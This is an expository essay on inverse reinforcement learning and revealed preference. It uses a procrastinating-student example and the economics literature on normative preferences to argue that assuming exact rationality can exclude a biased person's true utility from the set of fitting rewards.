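# Why a biased demonstrator can rule out the true utility, and not just leave it undetermined

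## Inferring a utility from behaviour, and why many utilities fit

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often try to infer what people value from what they choose. They describe a person's values with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score, and then ask which utility functions would make the observed choices rational. Paul Samuelson introduced this approach to economics in 1938, and economists call it revealed preference. For example, a shopper who buys apples when equally priced pears are available reveals that apples score at least as high as pears. Computer scientists call their version, for choices that unfold over many steps, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

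Inferring a utility from choices can go wrong in two ways. Sometimes the choices fit several utilities that differ in important respects, including the true one, which represents the person's actual interests. The true utility is then unidentified. In other cases, the observer makes a false assumption about how the person turns values into choices, and the true utility is excluded. More choices of the same kind cannot restore it, because new data can only remove candidates. A systematic bias, meaning an error that recurs in the same direction, can have this effect. Procrastination is one example.

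### Alice's deadline

The usual setting for IRL is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the agent can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action, and a numerical reward that the agent receives at each step. Many versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The utility of a whole course of events is the sum of its rewards, discounted if there is a discount factor, so recovering the reward also recovers the utility. A policy specifies, for every state, which action the agent takes or the probability that it takes each action.

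Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the reward is unknown, and the learner tries to infer it by observing the policy of a person, called the demonstrator.

Steinhardt and Evans give a simple example in an essay on what happens when IRL rests on a wrong model of the agent. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and can't do it after that. Each day she either works, which finishes the task but lowers her utility by 1, or waits, which has no immediate effect on her utility. Finishing adds R to her utility, minus 0.1 for each day of delay, and her true R is 5. The nine days and the loss of 1 for working come from the essay, while the 0.1 and the 5 are illustrative. An observer knows every number except R.

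Working on day 1 brings Alice 5 − 1 = 4. Working on day 2 brings 3.9, working on day 9 brings 3.2, and never working brings 0.

### The assumed link between values and choices

An observer can infer Alice's utility from her behaviour only by assuming something about how she chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such an assumption a behavioural model and treat it as a function f. Given a reward, f returns the policy that a person with that reward would follow in the environment. Every method of inferring values from behaviour contains some f, whether or not its designers write it down. Skalse and Abate remark that a full account of how people's rewards relate to their behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Practitioners use far simpler models.

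The simplest f is exact maximisation, where the person takes an action with the highest value in each state. The value of action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the person can expect if they take a and then act as well as possible. V(s) is the best total available from s, so an exact maximiser takes only actions for which Q(s, a) = V(s). On day 1, Alice's Q is 4 for working and 3.9 for waiting, because she can still work tomorrow if she waits.

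People slip, so many methods use noisy maximisation, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The person takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)):

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), with the sum over all available actions b.

The number β sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the behaviour approaches exact maximisation. With two actions whose values differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. For any β above 0, actions with higher value are more likely, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones.

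In a closely related model, maximum causal entropy, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, which favours plans that still work if they make a mistake. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a slower direct train instead of a faster route with connections they might miss.

The environment also affects f. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an adviser who prefers a treasure to a carrot but recommends the path to the carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner who does not know the terrain would wrongly infer that the adviser prefers the carrot. Because f combines so many assumptions, two learners with different models can infer different rewards from the same policy, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) stress in *Reward Compatibility*.

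### The rationalisable set

Given a behavioural model f and a record of someone's behaviour, the rationalisable set consists of every utility U for which f(U) equals that behaviour. If f is right, these are all the utilities that would have led the person to act as they did. IRL researchers call this the feasible reward set. Under exact maximisation, several policies can tie for best, so the set instead contains every reward for which the observed policy is one of the best.

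The set of utilities that fit a given behaviour is large, and researchers knew this early. In 1964, Kalman asked whether someone who observes an optimal controller can recover the cost function it minimises. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question back to him. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and called the existence of so many "degeneracy". They then proposed rules of thumb for choosing one, such as preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. Later algorithms used other selection rules. These rules don't shrink the set, and they don't guarantee that the chosen reward is the true one. More recent theory tries to describe the whole set.

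Under exact maximisation the test for membership is short. In every state, the action the demonstrator takes must have the highest Q of all the actions available. (Some definitions apply the test in all states. Lazzati and colleagues apply it only where the demonstrator actually goes, which suits a case like Alice's, since nobody who works on day 1 shows what they would have done on day 5.)

Suppose Alice works on day 1. For this to be her best action, working now must be at least as good as working tomorrow, so we need R − 1 ≥ R − 1.1, which holds for any R. Working now must also be at least as good as never working, which requires R − 1 ≥ 0. The rationalisable set is therefore every R of at least 1. It includes her true value of 5, but also 1, 50 and 5,000, so we can't tell from her choice which value is the true one.

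For the general case there is an explicit formula, which Lindner and colleagues worked out for problems with a fixed number of steps and which Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take as their starting point. It is easy to derive. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of wherever it leads, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state. If the observed policy is a best one, then Q(s, a) falls short of V(s) by some amount D(s, a), which is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for all others. Substituting and rearranging gives

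r(s, a) = −D(s, a) + V(s) − E[V(s′)].

Here the state includes the step number, V is zero after the last step, and γ multiplies the expectation if the problem has discounting. Every reward in the set has this form, and every choice of V and non-negative D gives a reward in the set.

The term −D is a penalty on actions the demonstrator never takes. Behaviour shows that these actions were no better than the ones taken, but not how much worse they were, so the penalty can be any size, including zero. The remainder, V(s) − E[V(s′)], is a shaping term, where V is the reward expected from a state onwards. When the demonstrator takes one of their usual actions, the reward for that step equals the expected fall in V. Behaviour places no restriction on V, so the learner can choose any V, including ones that make the reward arrive early or late.

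In Alice's example, the value ahead of her on day 1 is 4. If she works, the value ahead becomes 5, so the reward for working is 4 − 5 = −1, which is correct. If she waits, it becomes 3.9 and the penalty is 0.1, so the reward for waiting is −0.1 + 4 − 3.9 = 0, which is also correct.

If only one entry changes, so that the value ahead of her after working is 0 instead of 5, the formula gives a reward of 4 for working on day 1 and nothing for having finished. An Alice with these rewards enjoys writing and does not care about finishing the paper, but she behaves exactly like the real Alice. The observer can rule these rewards out only by already knowing that her reward for working is −1.

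### Why so many rewards fit

A constant reward fits any behaviour. If every action in every state earns the same, every policy is equally good, so whatever the demonstrator did was optimal. Normalising the rewards does not solve this. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require all rewards to be non-negative and to add up to one, which fixes their scale, but they still have to deal with a uniform reward that fits everything. Skalse and Abate mostly use a stricter definition of maximisation, in which the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability. This rules out the constant reward as soon as the demonstrator leaves any action unused, but it assumes more about people, who may well have a favourite among equally good options.

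Scale is another, harmless source of ambiguity. Multiplying all of an exact maximiser's rewards by a positive number does not change its best policy. Neither does adding a constant to every reward, provided the agent's choices do not affect the number of steps.

Potential shaping matters more. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. When the discounted rewards along a path are summed, the intermediate terms cancel, because each step adds a term that the next step subtracts. Over an infinite discounted future, only the starting state's −Φ remains, and the agent's actions can't change it. With a fixed deadline, the same holds if Φ is zero at the end. Shaping can therefore turn a means into an end without changing behaviour. For example, the Alice who loves writing is a shaped version of the real Alice, with Φ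 equal to the payoff still to come once the paper is done.

Finally, we can't observe what the demonstrator would have chosen in situations they never faced. Nobody offered Alice the task at a work cost of 3 or 10, so her behaviour shows only that R is at least 1.

Noise, perhaps surprisingly, removes some of this. An exact maximiser's policy reveals which actions are best and nothing about the margins. A noisy maximiser who takes an action one time in a hundred reveals roughly how bad it is. For a person who follows the entropy model, Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards that fit a policy π are exactly those of the form

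r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where λ measures the amount of noise and the learner knows its size. Compared with the earlier formula, the observed frequencies have replaced the free penalty D, and V is as free as before. The authors also give a counting argument. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 30 unknown rewards. Since the probabilities in each state sum to one, the policy supplies 20 independent numbers, and 10 unknowns are left, one value of V for each state. The constant reward is no longer a candidate unless the person really does choose at random, and with λ known the scale is fixed too.

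Alice's choices reveal more about R on some days than on others. If she is Boltzmann-noisy, the difference in value between working and waiting on day 1 is 0.1 for any R above 1.1, so even an unlimited record of her choices on day 1 would not distinguish R = 5 from R = 50. Her choices on day 9 would, because the probability that she works then depends on R. With β = 1, if the task is still undone on day 9, she works 96% of the time when R is 5 and 77% when R is 3.

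How much the leftover ambiguity matters depends on what the learner does with the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate show that if the demonstrator is a noisy maximiser of either kind, all the rewards in the set rank all policies identically in the environment where the learner observed the behaviour. A learner who stays in that environment can therefore optimise any of them and do as well as possible by the true reward. If the demonstrator is an exact maximiser, the rewards can rank suboptimal policies differently, even on the stricter reading, where they all share the same optimal policies. Neither result carries over to a new environment.

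### Watching the same person elsewhere

We often want to know the reward so that we can predict behaviour in new environments. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a pattern fitted to past behaviour may fail just when a government needs it to predict the effects of a new policy. Predicting behaviour under new rules requires the rewards people actually face, not just any reward that reproduces their past behaviour. For example, suppose a ghostwriter offers Alice the finished paper on day 1 for 0.5. The real Alice should accept, since buying the paper brings her 4.5 and writing it herself brings only 4. The Alice who loves writing should refuse.

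In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability is the kind no experiment can remove. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) on four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so choosing between them is like choosing between dollars and cents. They also put the constant reward in this category, because no experiment on an exact maximiser can rule it out. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some other environment, but the observed one doesn't separate them.

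In their example, an agent in a walled grid always walks to a square x by the shortest route. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may also be rewarding but less so, and the agent passes through y when this adds no steps. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour in this grid perfectly, but moving the walls can distinguish them. In one new arrangement, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that y has value and bounds how much.

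A reward that explains the behaviour in every environment must lie in the intersection of the environments' rationalisable sets. For Alice, if she still works on day 1 when the work cost is raised to 3, then R is at least 3. If she declines when it is raised to 6, then R is at most 6. A few more offers would narrow the range around 5.

Amin and Singh turn this idea into an algorithm for an experimenter who can choose any transition rule. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay put or switch to the partner state, to learn which state in each pair is better. Each round eliminates half the candidates, so the experimenter finds the best and worst states in a few rounds. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there permanently and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the gamble's odds by repeatedly halving the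 interval until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of environments required grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the precision.

As they acknowledge, nobody has that kind of control over another agent's world. In a more modest simulation, the experimenter could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

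Two environments can be enough to infer the reward of noisy maximisers. Cao and colleagues consider two people who share a reward but have different discount factors or face different transition rules. If the two problems differ enough, in a sense the paper defines exactly, then either the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant, or no reward explains both. The latter cannot happen if both people really are noisy maximisers of the same reward.

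The ambiguity from shaping can be representational or experimental, depending on the form of the reward. If the reward depends only on the state and action, a shaped reward is built for one transition rule, and behaviour in a different environment can distinguish it from the original. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the original under every transition rule, as long as the discount factor doesn't change. How much a learner can find out from new environments therefore depends partly on the form of reward it assumes.

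More data from a single environment is a weaker remedy. Metelli and colleagues study how many samples a learner needs to estimate the rationalisable set of an exact maximiser when it must learn both the policy and the transition rule by sampling. For a problem with H steps, S states and A actions, any method that reaches precision ε with failure probability at most δ needs on the order of (H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S) samples, and uniform sampling comes close to that. More data therefore reduces the statistical error, but the estimate still converges to the entire set, which includes the constant reward.

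### What a correct model guarantees

If f is the process that really produced the behaviour, the rationalisable set always contains the true utility, U*. The behaviour is then f(U*), and the set contains every U with f(U) = f(U*), which includes U* itself. Observing more environments can shrink the set of utilities that fit all the behaviour, but it can't remove U*, because U* is in the set for each environment and therefore in their intersection.

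The guarantee is only that U* is among the utilities that fit the behaviour. A selection rule can still pick the wrong one, and a small sample can mislead the learner about the demonstrator's behaviour. The learner must also search a class of rewards that includes U*.

The result is so easy to prove that its premise is easy to forget, but Kim and colleagues state it explicitly. They study demonstrators who all fall short of the best policy, and they declare a limit on how far short each one falls. Each limit rules out some rewards, so adding demonstrators can shrink the remaining set but never enlarge it. To show that this set still contains the rewards they are looking for, they assume that none of the declared limits is too strict. If one is, the true reward is ruled out, and every later step of the method still goes through as before.

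If Alice works on day 1 because working is best, the premise holds, and no series of honest offers, each answered in the same rational way, will remove R = 5 from the set. But if she cares just as much about the paper and waits, her behaviour rules out R = 5, the true value, because an exact maximiser with R = 5 never waits.

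## What makes a utility the normative one

We know Alice's true R is 5 only because we invented the example. When a real person lets a deadline pass, an observer can conclude that she valued the paper and procrastinated, or that she never cared much about it. The second explanation doesn't require her to have made a mistake. To call her behaviour procrastination, the observer needs evidence or an assumption about what she values, beyond the missed deadline itself.

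Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that rationalise a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Economists usually treat the two as the same, and often there is no reason to distinguish them, as when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. But when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, her choice probably reflects confusion about risk as well as taste, since workers in surveys rate their employer's stock, on average, as less risky than a diversified mutual fund.

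The true utility is the one that represents the demonstrator's normative preferences, so we can also call it the normative utility. If we assume the demonstrator maximises utility exactly, the rationalisable set contains the utilities that represent their revealed preferences.

### Where the two come apart

Beshears and colleagues describe five conditions that make a gap more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing and choices over time. Most of their evidence comes from American workplace retirement plans, called 401(k) plans.

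Passive choice means accepting a default that someone else picked. Four companies used to ask employees to sign up for a savings plan, then began enrolling them automatically and letting them opt out. Six months after starting work, 25% to 43% of employees had joined under the old rule and 86% to 96% under the new one. Employees could join or stay out under either rule, and three of the four companies made large contributions for those who joined. An observer who took enrolment as evidence of a taste for saving would conclude from the old rule's figures that most employees didn't want the plan, and from the new rule's figures that nearly all did.

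Complexity leads people to put off choosing, pushes them towards simpler options and makes their choices noisier. Participation in a plan is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on its menu. When two firms offered non-participants a simple way to join with one preselected package, participation rose by 10 to 22 points, even though every other option was still available. Distant consequences are complex too. We can't tell from its savings rate alone whether a household that saves little is impatient and forecasts its future health costs correctly, or is patient and greatly underestimates them.

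Limited experience matters because people learn mostly from feedback, and a middle-aged worker gets almost none on whether she is saving enough. People also learn little from others' misfortunes. When Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt and wiped out their employees' holdings of company stock, workers at other firms did little to reduce their holdings of their own employers' stock. Marketing can also sell people something they have no reason to want. Funds that track the S&P 500 stock index offer essentially the same product, yet some charge about ten times as much as others. Differences in customer service do not explain the range of fees.

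One person's choices over time can reveal two conflicting sets of preferences. Suppose an investment costs 4 units of utility and returns 6 one period later, and a present-biased person gives full weight to the present and half weight to everything later. In advance, the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to her, so she plans to make it. When the day comes, it is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so she doesn't. We need a further assumption to say which preference is normative. Even consistent discounting may not be normative. Households' savings choices imply a discount rate of about 5% a year. Beshears and colleagues consider the risk of dying the only easily defended reason to discount, and in 1996 that risk was about 0.2% a year for a 40-year-old American.

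### Six partial measures

None of these conditions proves that a particular choice was a mistake. Beshears and colleagues propose six methods for estimating people's normative preferences. They consider all six imperfect and recommend using them together.

- Structural estimation starts with a model of behaviour that includes the suspected biases. The economist fits the model to data and then uses explicit normative axioms to decide which of the fitted parameters count as preferences, for example keeping a person's attitude to risk and discarding her present bias. The method is costly, and it can go wrong if the model is wrong.
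- Active decisions remove the default. One firm told new employees to make a choice within 30 days, and about 95% did. Enrolment under such a rule falls between the sign-up and automatic rates, slightly closer to the automatic one. This corrects only the errors that defaults cause.
- Asymptotic choice means what people do after long experience. New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as holders with at least four years' experience, and each time someone pays a fee, the chance that they pay it again the next month drops by a third. They evidently weren't buying the service of paying late. But this works only where circumstances are stable and people get feedback.
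- Aggregated choices can reveal what people want on average if individual errors cancel out. Errors that many people share, as with employer stock, do not cancel, and an average also hides real differences between people.
- Self-reports record what people say they want. At one company, two thirds of survey respondents said they saved too little. A third of these planned to save more within two months, and almost none did. People may answer to make a good impression, but Beshears and colleagues think it would be strange to ignore their stated views altogether.
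- Informed preferences are the choices of people with relevant training, supplemented by expert advice. A little education often has no effect. A two-page survey that explained the benefit of the employer's contribution did not get non-participants to enrol. Some "education" is also just marketing.

The measures can disagree. In a lecture, Laibson (2010) gave typical participation rates after a year of employment: 40% when employees must sign up, 50% when signing up takes one tick in a box, 70% when they have to choose and 90% when the firm enrols them. He then asked which was the normative preference. All four rates are observed behaviour, so we can't answer his question by counting more enrolments.

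Beshears and colleagues suggest that governments should offer advice where the measures tend to agree, leave people free to ignore it, and not intervene where the measures conflict. For retirement saving, they think many measures agree with one another but differ from what households do. That seems a reasonable basis for advice, but it depends on assumptions about which evidence to trust, and the choices themselves don't provide those assumptions.

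### Error-free choice is not enough

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, use a deliberately absurd example to show that we need such assumptions even for a perfectly rational person.

Suppose a person cares about what she gets and also about what else she could have had. Write u(x | S) for her utility from getting x when S is the set of available outcomes, and suppose that

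u(death | {death}) > u(cake | {cake})

u(cake | {cake, death}) > u(death | {cake, death}).

"Death" here means a painful death. Whenever she can choose, she correctly picks cake, because choosing cake gives her more utility than choosing death. Yet she would be best off if someone imposed death on her without giving her a choice. Her behaviour shows only that she gets more utility from cake when both outcomes are available, which places no restriction on how she ranks outcomes that other people impose on her.

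Asking her to choose between a menu with only death on it and one with only cake doesn't help. Once she can choose between the menus, both outcomes are available to her, so she picks cake again.

Nobody believes that people are like this, but that is common sense, and no record of choices could rule it out. Economists normally assume that people's well-being depends on what they get and not on the other options they had. Machine-learning researchers use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions like this, which connect behaviour to what is good for the person. In an earlier article, *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin make the general point that any observed behaviour, combined with any claim about which environments are good for people, is consistent with utility maximisation.

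In another of their examples, a person always shares when she can. She may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and be happier if the opportunity never came up. Both utilities produce this behavior. Amin and Singh's term for this is representational unidentifiability, and it matters here because the two utilities imply opposite policies.

The same article points out a difficulty with calling a choice a mistake. If someone picks x when y is also available, we can try to compare her well-being with that of someone who had only y. But no data seems able to show whether she would have been happier picking y from the same menu, since she didn't pick it. Calling a choice a mistake therefore always requires an assumption, usually that y would have made the chooser just as happy whether or not x was available.

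### Is there a true preference behind choice?

Some economists conclude that they should do without normative utilities. The best-known defence of this position is Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). They hold that the purpose of economics is to explain and predict choices, and that a utility function is a way of describing those choices. On this view, a person has no separate utility that their choices could fail to serve.

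The most effective reply is that economists who avoid talk of minds still make assumptions about well-being that choices cannot test. Kőszegi and Rabin find one in Gul and Pesendorfer's 2001 model of temptation. In that model, a person may eat candy when both candy and an apple are available, yet be better off if only the apple is available. The model assumes that this can't be true of her if she chooses the menu with both over the menu with only the apple. But she might be happier without candy in the house and never arrange this because she would have to admit that she can't resist it. Her choices would be the same, but the conclusion about her welfare would be reversed. *How mindless is standard economics really?*, a direct response to Gul and Pesendorfer, also argues that standard economics has content that no choice procedure can reveal.

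This reply doesn't apply to an economist who only wants to predict behaviour. Kőszegi and Rabin also accept that preferences hidden by mistakes may be useless for studying which institutions people would agree to, since people would never express those preferences in reaching agreement. But anyone who infers a utility in order to act in a person's interests has taken a position on what those interests are.

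A second worry is that the definitions of mistakes and true preferences can be circular. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, warns that economists often identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and then infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. Neither can be identified without already knowing the other.

Bernheim's own way out is to define mistakes by what the person misunderstood. Norma has to choose between a red box containing apples and a yellow one containing pears. She misremembers and thinks the yellow box contains bananas, which she likes better than apples, so she takes it. If she looked inside, she would take the red box, because she likes apples better than pears. We can call her choice a mistake without knowing her true preferences in advance, since we know that her belief about the box was false and can find out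 what she would choose with both boxes open. Bernheim would defer to people's judgements about the things they care about for their own sake, and to their judgements about means when these are correctly informed. (Kőszegi and Rabin use bets to expose false beliefs, which serves the same purpose.)

This breaks the circle for errors about facts, but not every suspected bias is such an error. If Alice waits because she wrongly expects to work tomorrow, Bernheim's definition can count that misjudgement of her own behaviour as a mistake. If she knows she will keep waiting, it is harder to say what she has misunderstood. Many economists would side with her long-run plans. Bernheim objects that the same model of behaviour also fits the view that people should live in the moment and tend to overthink the future. He wonders whether economists who prefer the long-run view are workaholics who want others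 to be like them. He accepts the medical consensus that addiction is a problem, however, because there is separate evidence about how addiction works.

Bernheim also doubts that true preferences exist before anyone asks about them. He thinks people weigh up the parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights can vary with the context. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise much of behavioural welfare economics on similar grounds. Economists in that field often try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, a method Infante and colleagues call preference purification. They argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell,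 and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from the experiment whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

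Better reasoning might not settle such cases. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. They give him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. If his reasons still don't determine whether cake or fruit is better for him, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. The improved Joe may be as sensitive to the display as the original, and if so, the original had no hidden preference between cake and fruit.

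Defenders of purification can answer that purified preferences don't have to exist inside anyone. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification makes sense without an inner agent if it is understood in terms of structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, also finds it more plausible to treat purified preferences as the ones a person ought to have, given her actual desires and commitments.

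I would expect that answer to save the idea of a normative standard, but Thoma shows why it often can't deliver a complete one.

Suppose you are choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large one near nature with a long commute. You pick the small flat after an annoying journey, and the large one when the estate agent's office has pictures of the countryside on the wall. Even if you ought to settle on one ranking and stick to it, your desires may not determine which one, since you may have no exact rate at which you trade space against travel time. Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer, from the premise that people ought to have precise preferences, that we can measure their welfare precisely.

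Infante and colleagues concede that some mistakes are uncontroversial. In some retail markets, competing suppliers sell identical energy at different prices, and customers faced with complicated tariffs often fail to pick the cheapest. We can reasonably say that these customers would rather pay less.

### What the exclusion claim needs

The claim that biased behaviour can rule out the true utility requires only a standard by which at least one observed choice was strictly worse than an available alternative. The energy case provides such a standard, without assuming an inner rational agent or a complete ranking of everything.

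Let U be a utility that expresses such a standard, and suppose the person chose a when b was available, even though U(b) > U(a). A learner who assumes exact maximisation keeps U only if U(a) ≥ U(b), so it discards U. It also discards every other utility that ranks b above a, whatever values that utility assigns to other outcomes. If instead U(a) = U(b), the choice was not a strict mistake and does not rule out U. A learner whose behavioural model allows for the error may keep U even after a strict mistake.

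Suppose a customer pays $110 for energy that another supplier sells for $100. A learner that assumes she compares tariffs perfectly must discard every utility function under which she would rather have kept the $10. This leaves only those under which she doesn't mind losing the money, or likes the more expensive supplier enough to make up for it.

The argument is the same wherever the standard comes from. It could be the person's own considered plan, her informed choice in Bernheim's sense, or a ranking that a doctor adopts for an unconscious patient. Infante and colleagues allow for the last of these, since they would let an adviser adjust inconsistent preferences to fit a model, provided nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really wanted. People who reject a given standard can deny that its loss matters, but the learner has still ruled out the utility that expresses it.

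If a person's desires permit several normative utilities, we can apply the test to each. Overpaying for identical energy is a mistake under all of them, so the learner rules them all out. Renting the small flat is a mistake only under those that rank the large one higher. The learner discards these and keeps others that are equally permissible, so it infers a more definite preference than the person has. A change of mind can lead the learner to discard every permissible utility, even if no single choice is a mistake under all of them. For example, if the person would pay an extra euro for the small flat on Monday and an extra euro for the large one on Tuesday, no fixed ranking on which money matters fits both choices.

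The claim that a biased demonstrator can rule out the true utility holds in fewer cases when the normative ranking is incomplete. Under Bernheim's criterion, one option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the worse one when the better one is available, counting only choices that deserve deference. Suppose the lowest price someone would accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how we frame the question, and none of the framings misleads her. Bernheim would conclude only that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her. If she misreads an offer and sells for $1, a learner who takes the sale at face value infers that the object is worth at most $1 to her, which excludes the whole range. If she sells for $4, she has made no mistake by this criterion. The learner wrongly narrows the range to between $3 and $4, but some acceptable values remain.

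Finally, suppose a person has no normative utility, because nothing beyond her choices determines what is good for her. Then none of her choices is a mistake, and there is no true utility for the learner to exclude or recover. The utility it infers may still predict what she will do, but that gives us no reason to think that acting on it would benefit her.

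## How a systematic bias removes the true utility from the set

Suppose the demonstrator does have a normative utility, but at least one of her choices fails to maximize it. The energy customer who overpaid by $10 made a single choice between two prices, so her mistake was easy to find. But in most behaviour that IRL studies, an action is good or bad because of its consequences, and a mistake can lie in a plan that the learner never sees. The argument that the learner rules out the true utility is almost the same as for a single choice.

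### The argument, premise by premise

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes such cases with two functions, one for the link the learner assumes between utility and behaviour and one for the actual link. The argument has four premises when applied to exact maximisation.

1. The learner assumes a behavioural model f. Here f is exact maximisation.
2. The behaviour really comes from another process, g, which includes the person's biases. If her true utility is U*, the learner observes g(U*).
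3. The learner keeps a utility only if f could have produced the observed behaviour from it. Every observed action must therefore have the highest Q available in its state, with Q calculated from the candidate utility.
4. In some state s that the learner observed, the person took action a although another available action, a′, is strictly better by her true utility: Q*(s, a′) > Q*(s, a).

Therefore, U* is not in the rationalisable set. If it were, premise 3 would require Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′), which contradicts premise 4.

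The proof uses only one state, so an exact-maximisation learner rules out U* after observing a single strict mistake, even if the person chose correctly everywhere else. The mistake can be of any size greater than zero. If every observed action is among the best by the true utility, U* stays in the set.

Every reward in the rationalisable set has the form −D + V − E[V′], where the shortfall D is zero for every action the person takes. When she makes a strict mistake, the true shortfall of her action is positive. The learner sets it to zero, attributing the mistake to what she wants rather than to how she chooses, so every reward in the set differs from the true one somewhere.

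### Alice waits

As before, Alice has nine days, working lowers her utility by 1, each day of delay lowers it by 0.1, and her true R is 5. This time she waits on day 1.

The learner is given every number except R and computes which values of R would make waiting best. If Alice waits and works tomorrow, she gets R − 1.1, which is always worse than the R − 1 she would get by working now. Her only alternative is never to work, which brings 0. Waiting is therefore best only if R − 1 ≤ 0. As Steinhardt and Evans remark, a fully rational agent does the task on the first day or not at all. The learner keeps every R of at most 1 and discards the rest, including 5.

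Her mistake was small. If she works on day 2, waiting has lowered her utility by only 0.1. But although the paper's true value is 5, the learner's set contains only utilities in which the paper is worth no more than the effort of writing it.

Economists have a standard explanation for why people put off work they care about. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), study a person who must do a task once within a fixed number of periods. She has the same present bias as the investor who planned to invest and then didn't, and she gives weight b to everything later. If she is naive, she also believes that her future self won't have this bias.

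Let Alice be naive, with b = 0.5. The effort of working comes immediately and the benefit comes later, so on day 1 she compares

working today: −1 + bR

working tomorrow: b(R − 0.1 − 1) = bR − 1.1b.

Waiting looks better whenever 1.1b < 1, which is the same as

1 − b > 0.1b.

The left side is what she gains by moving the effort to a day when it counts for only b. The right side is what she loses from a day's delay, also discounted. With b = 0.5, the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 0.05, so she waits. She faces the same comparison each morning and keeps waiting until the last day, when she can't delay any further and works.

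R appears on both lines and cancels, so Alice waits on day 1 whether the paper is worth 5, 50 or 5,000 to her. She also waits if R is so low that she would rather never write it. Her first wait therefore carries no information about R, yet the learner infers a firm upper limit on R from it.

*Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) shows why people don't always procrastinate less when more is at stake. In its model, a person plans to do whichever task has the best long-run payoff after allowing for her bias. Whether she does it depends on how the immediate effort compares with the benefit she would lose by a brief delay. A more valuable option can therefore lead her to do nothing.

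We can see this with a much less biased Alice, for whom b = 0.95. Waiting now costs her 0.095 and gains her only 0.05, so she writes her paper on day 1. Now let her choose between that paper and a longer one that costs 6 to write and is worth 20. She much prefers the longer one, but postponing an effort of 6 gains her 0.3 and a day's delay still costs only 0.095, so she waits. The learner concludes that the short paper is worth at most 1 to her and the long one at most 6. Adding a better option has therefore made the learner rule out the true values of both papers.

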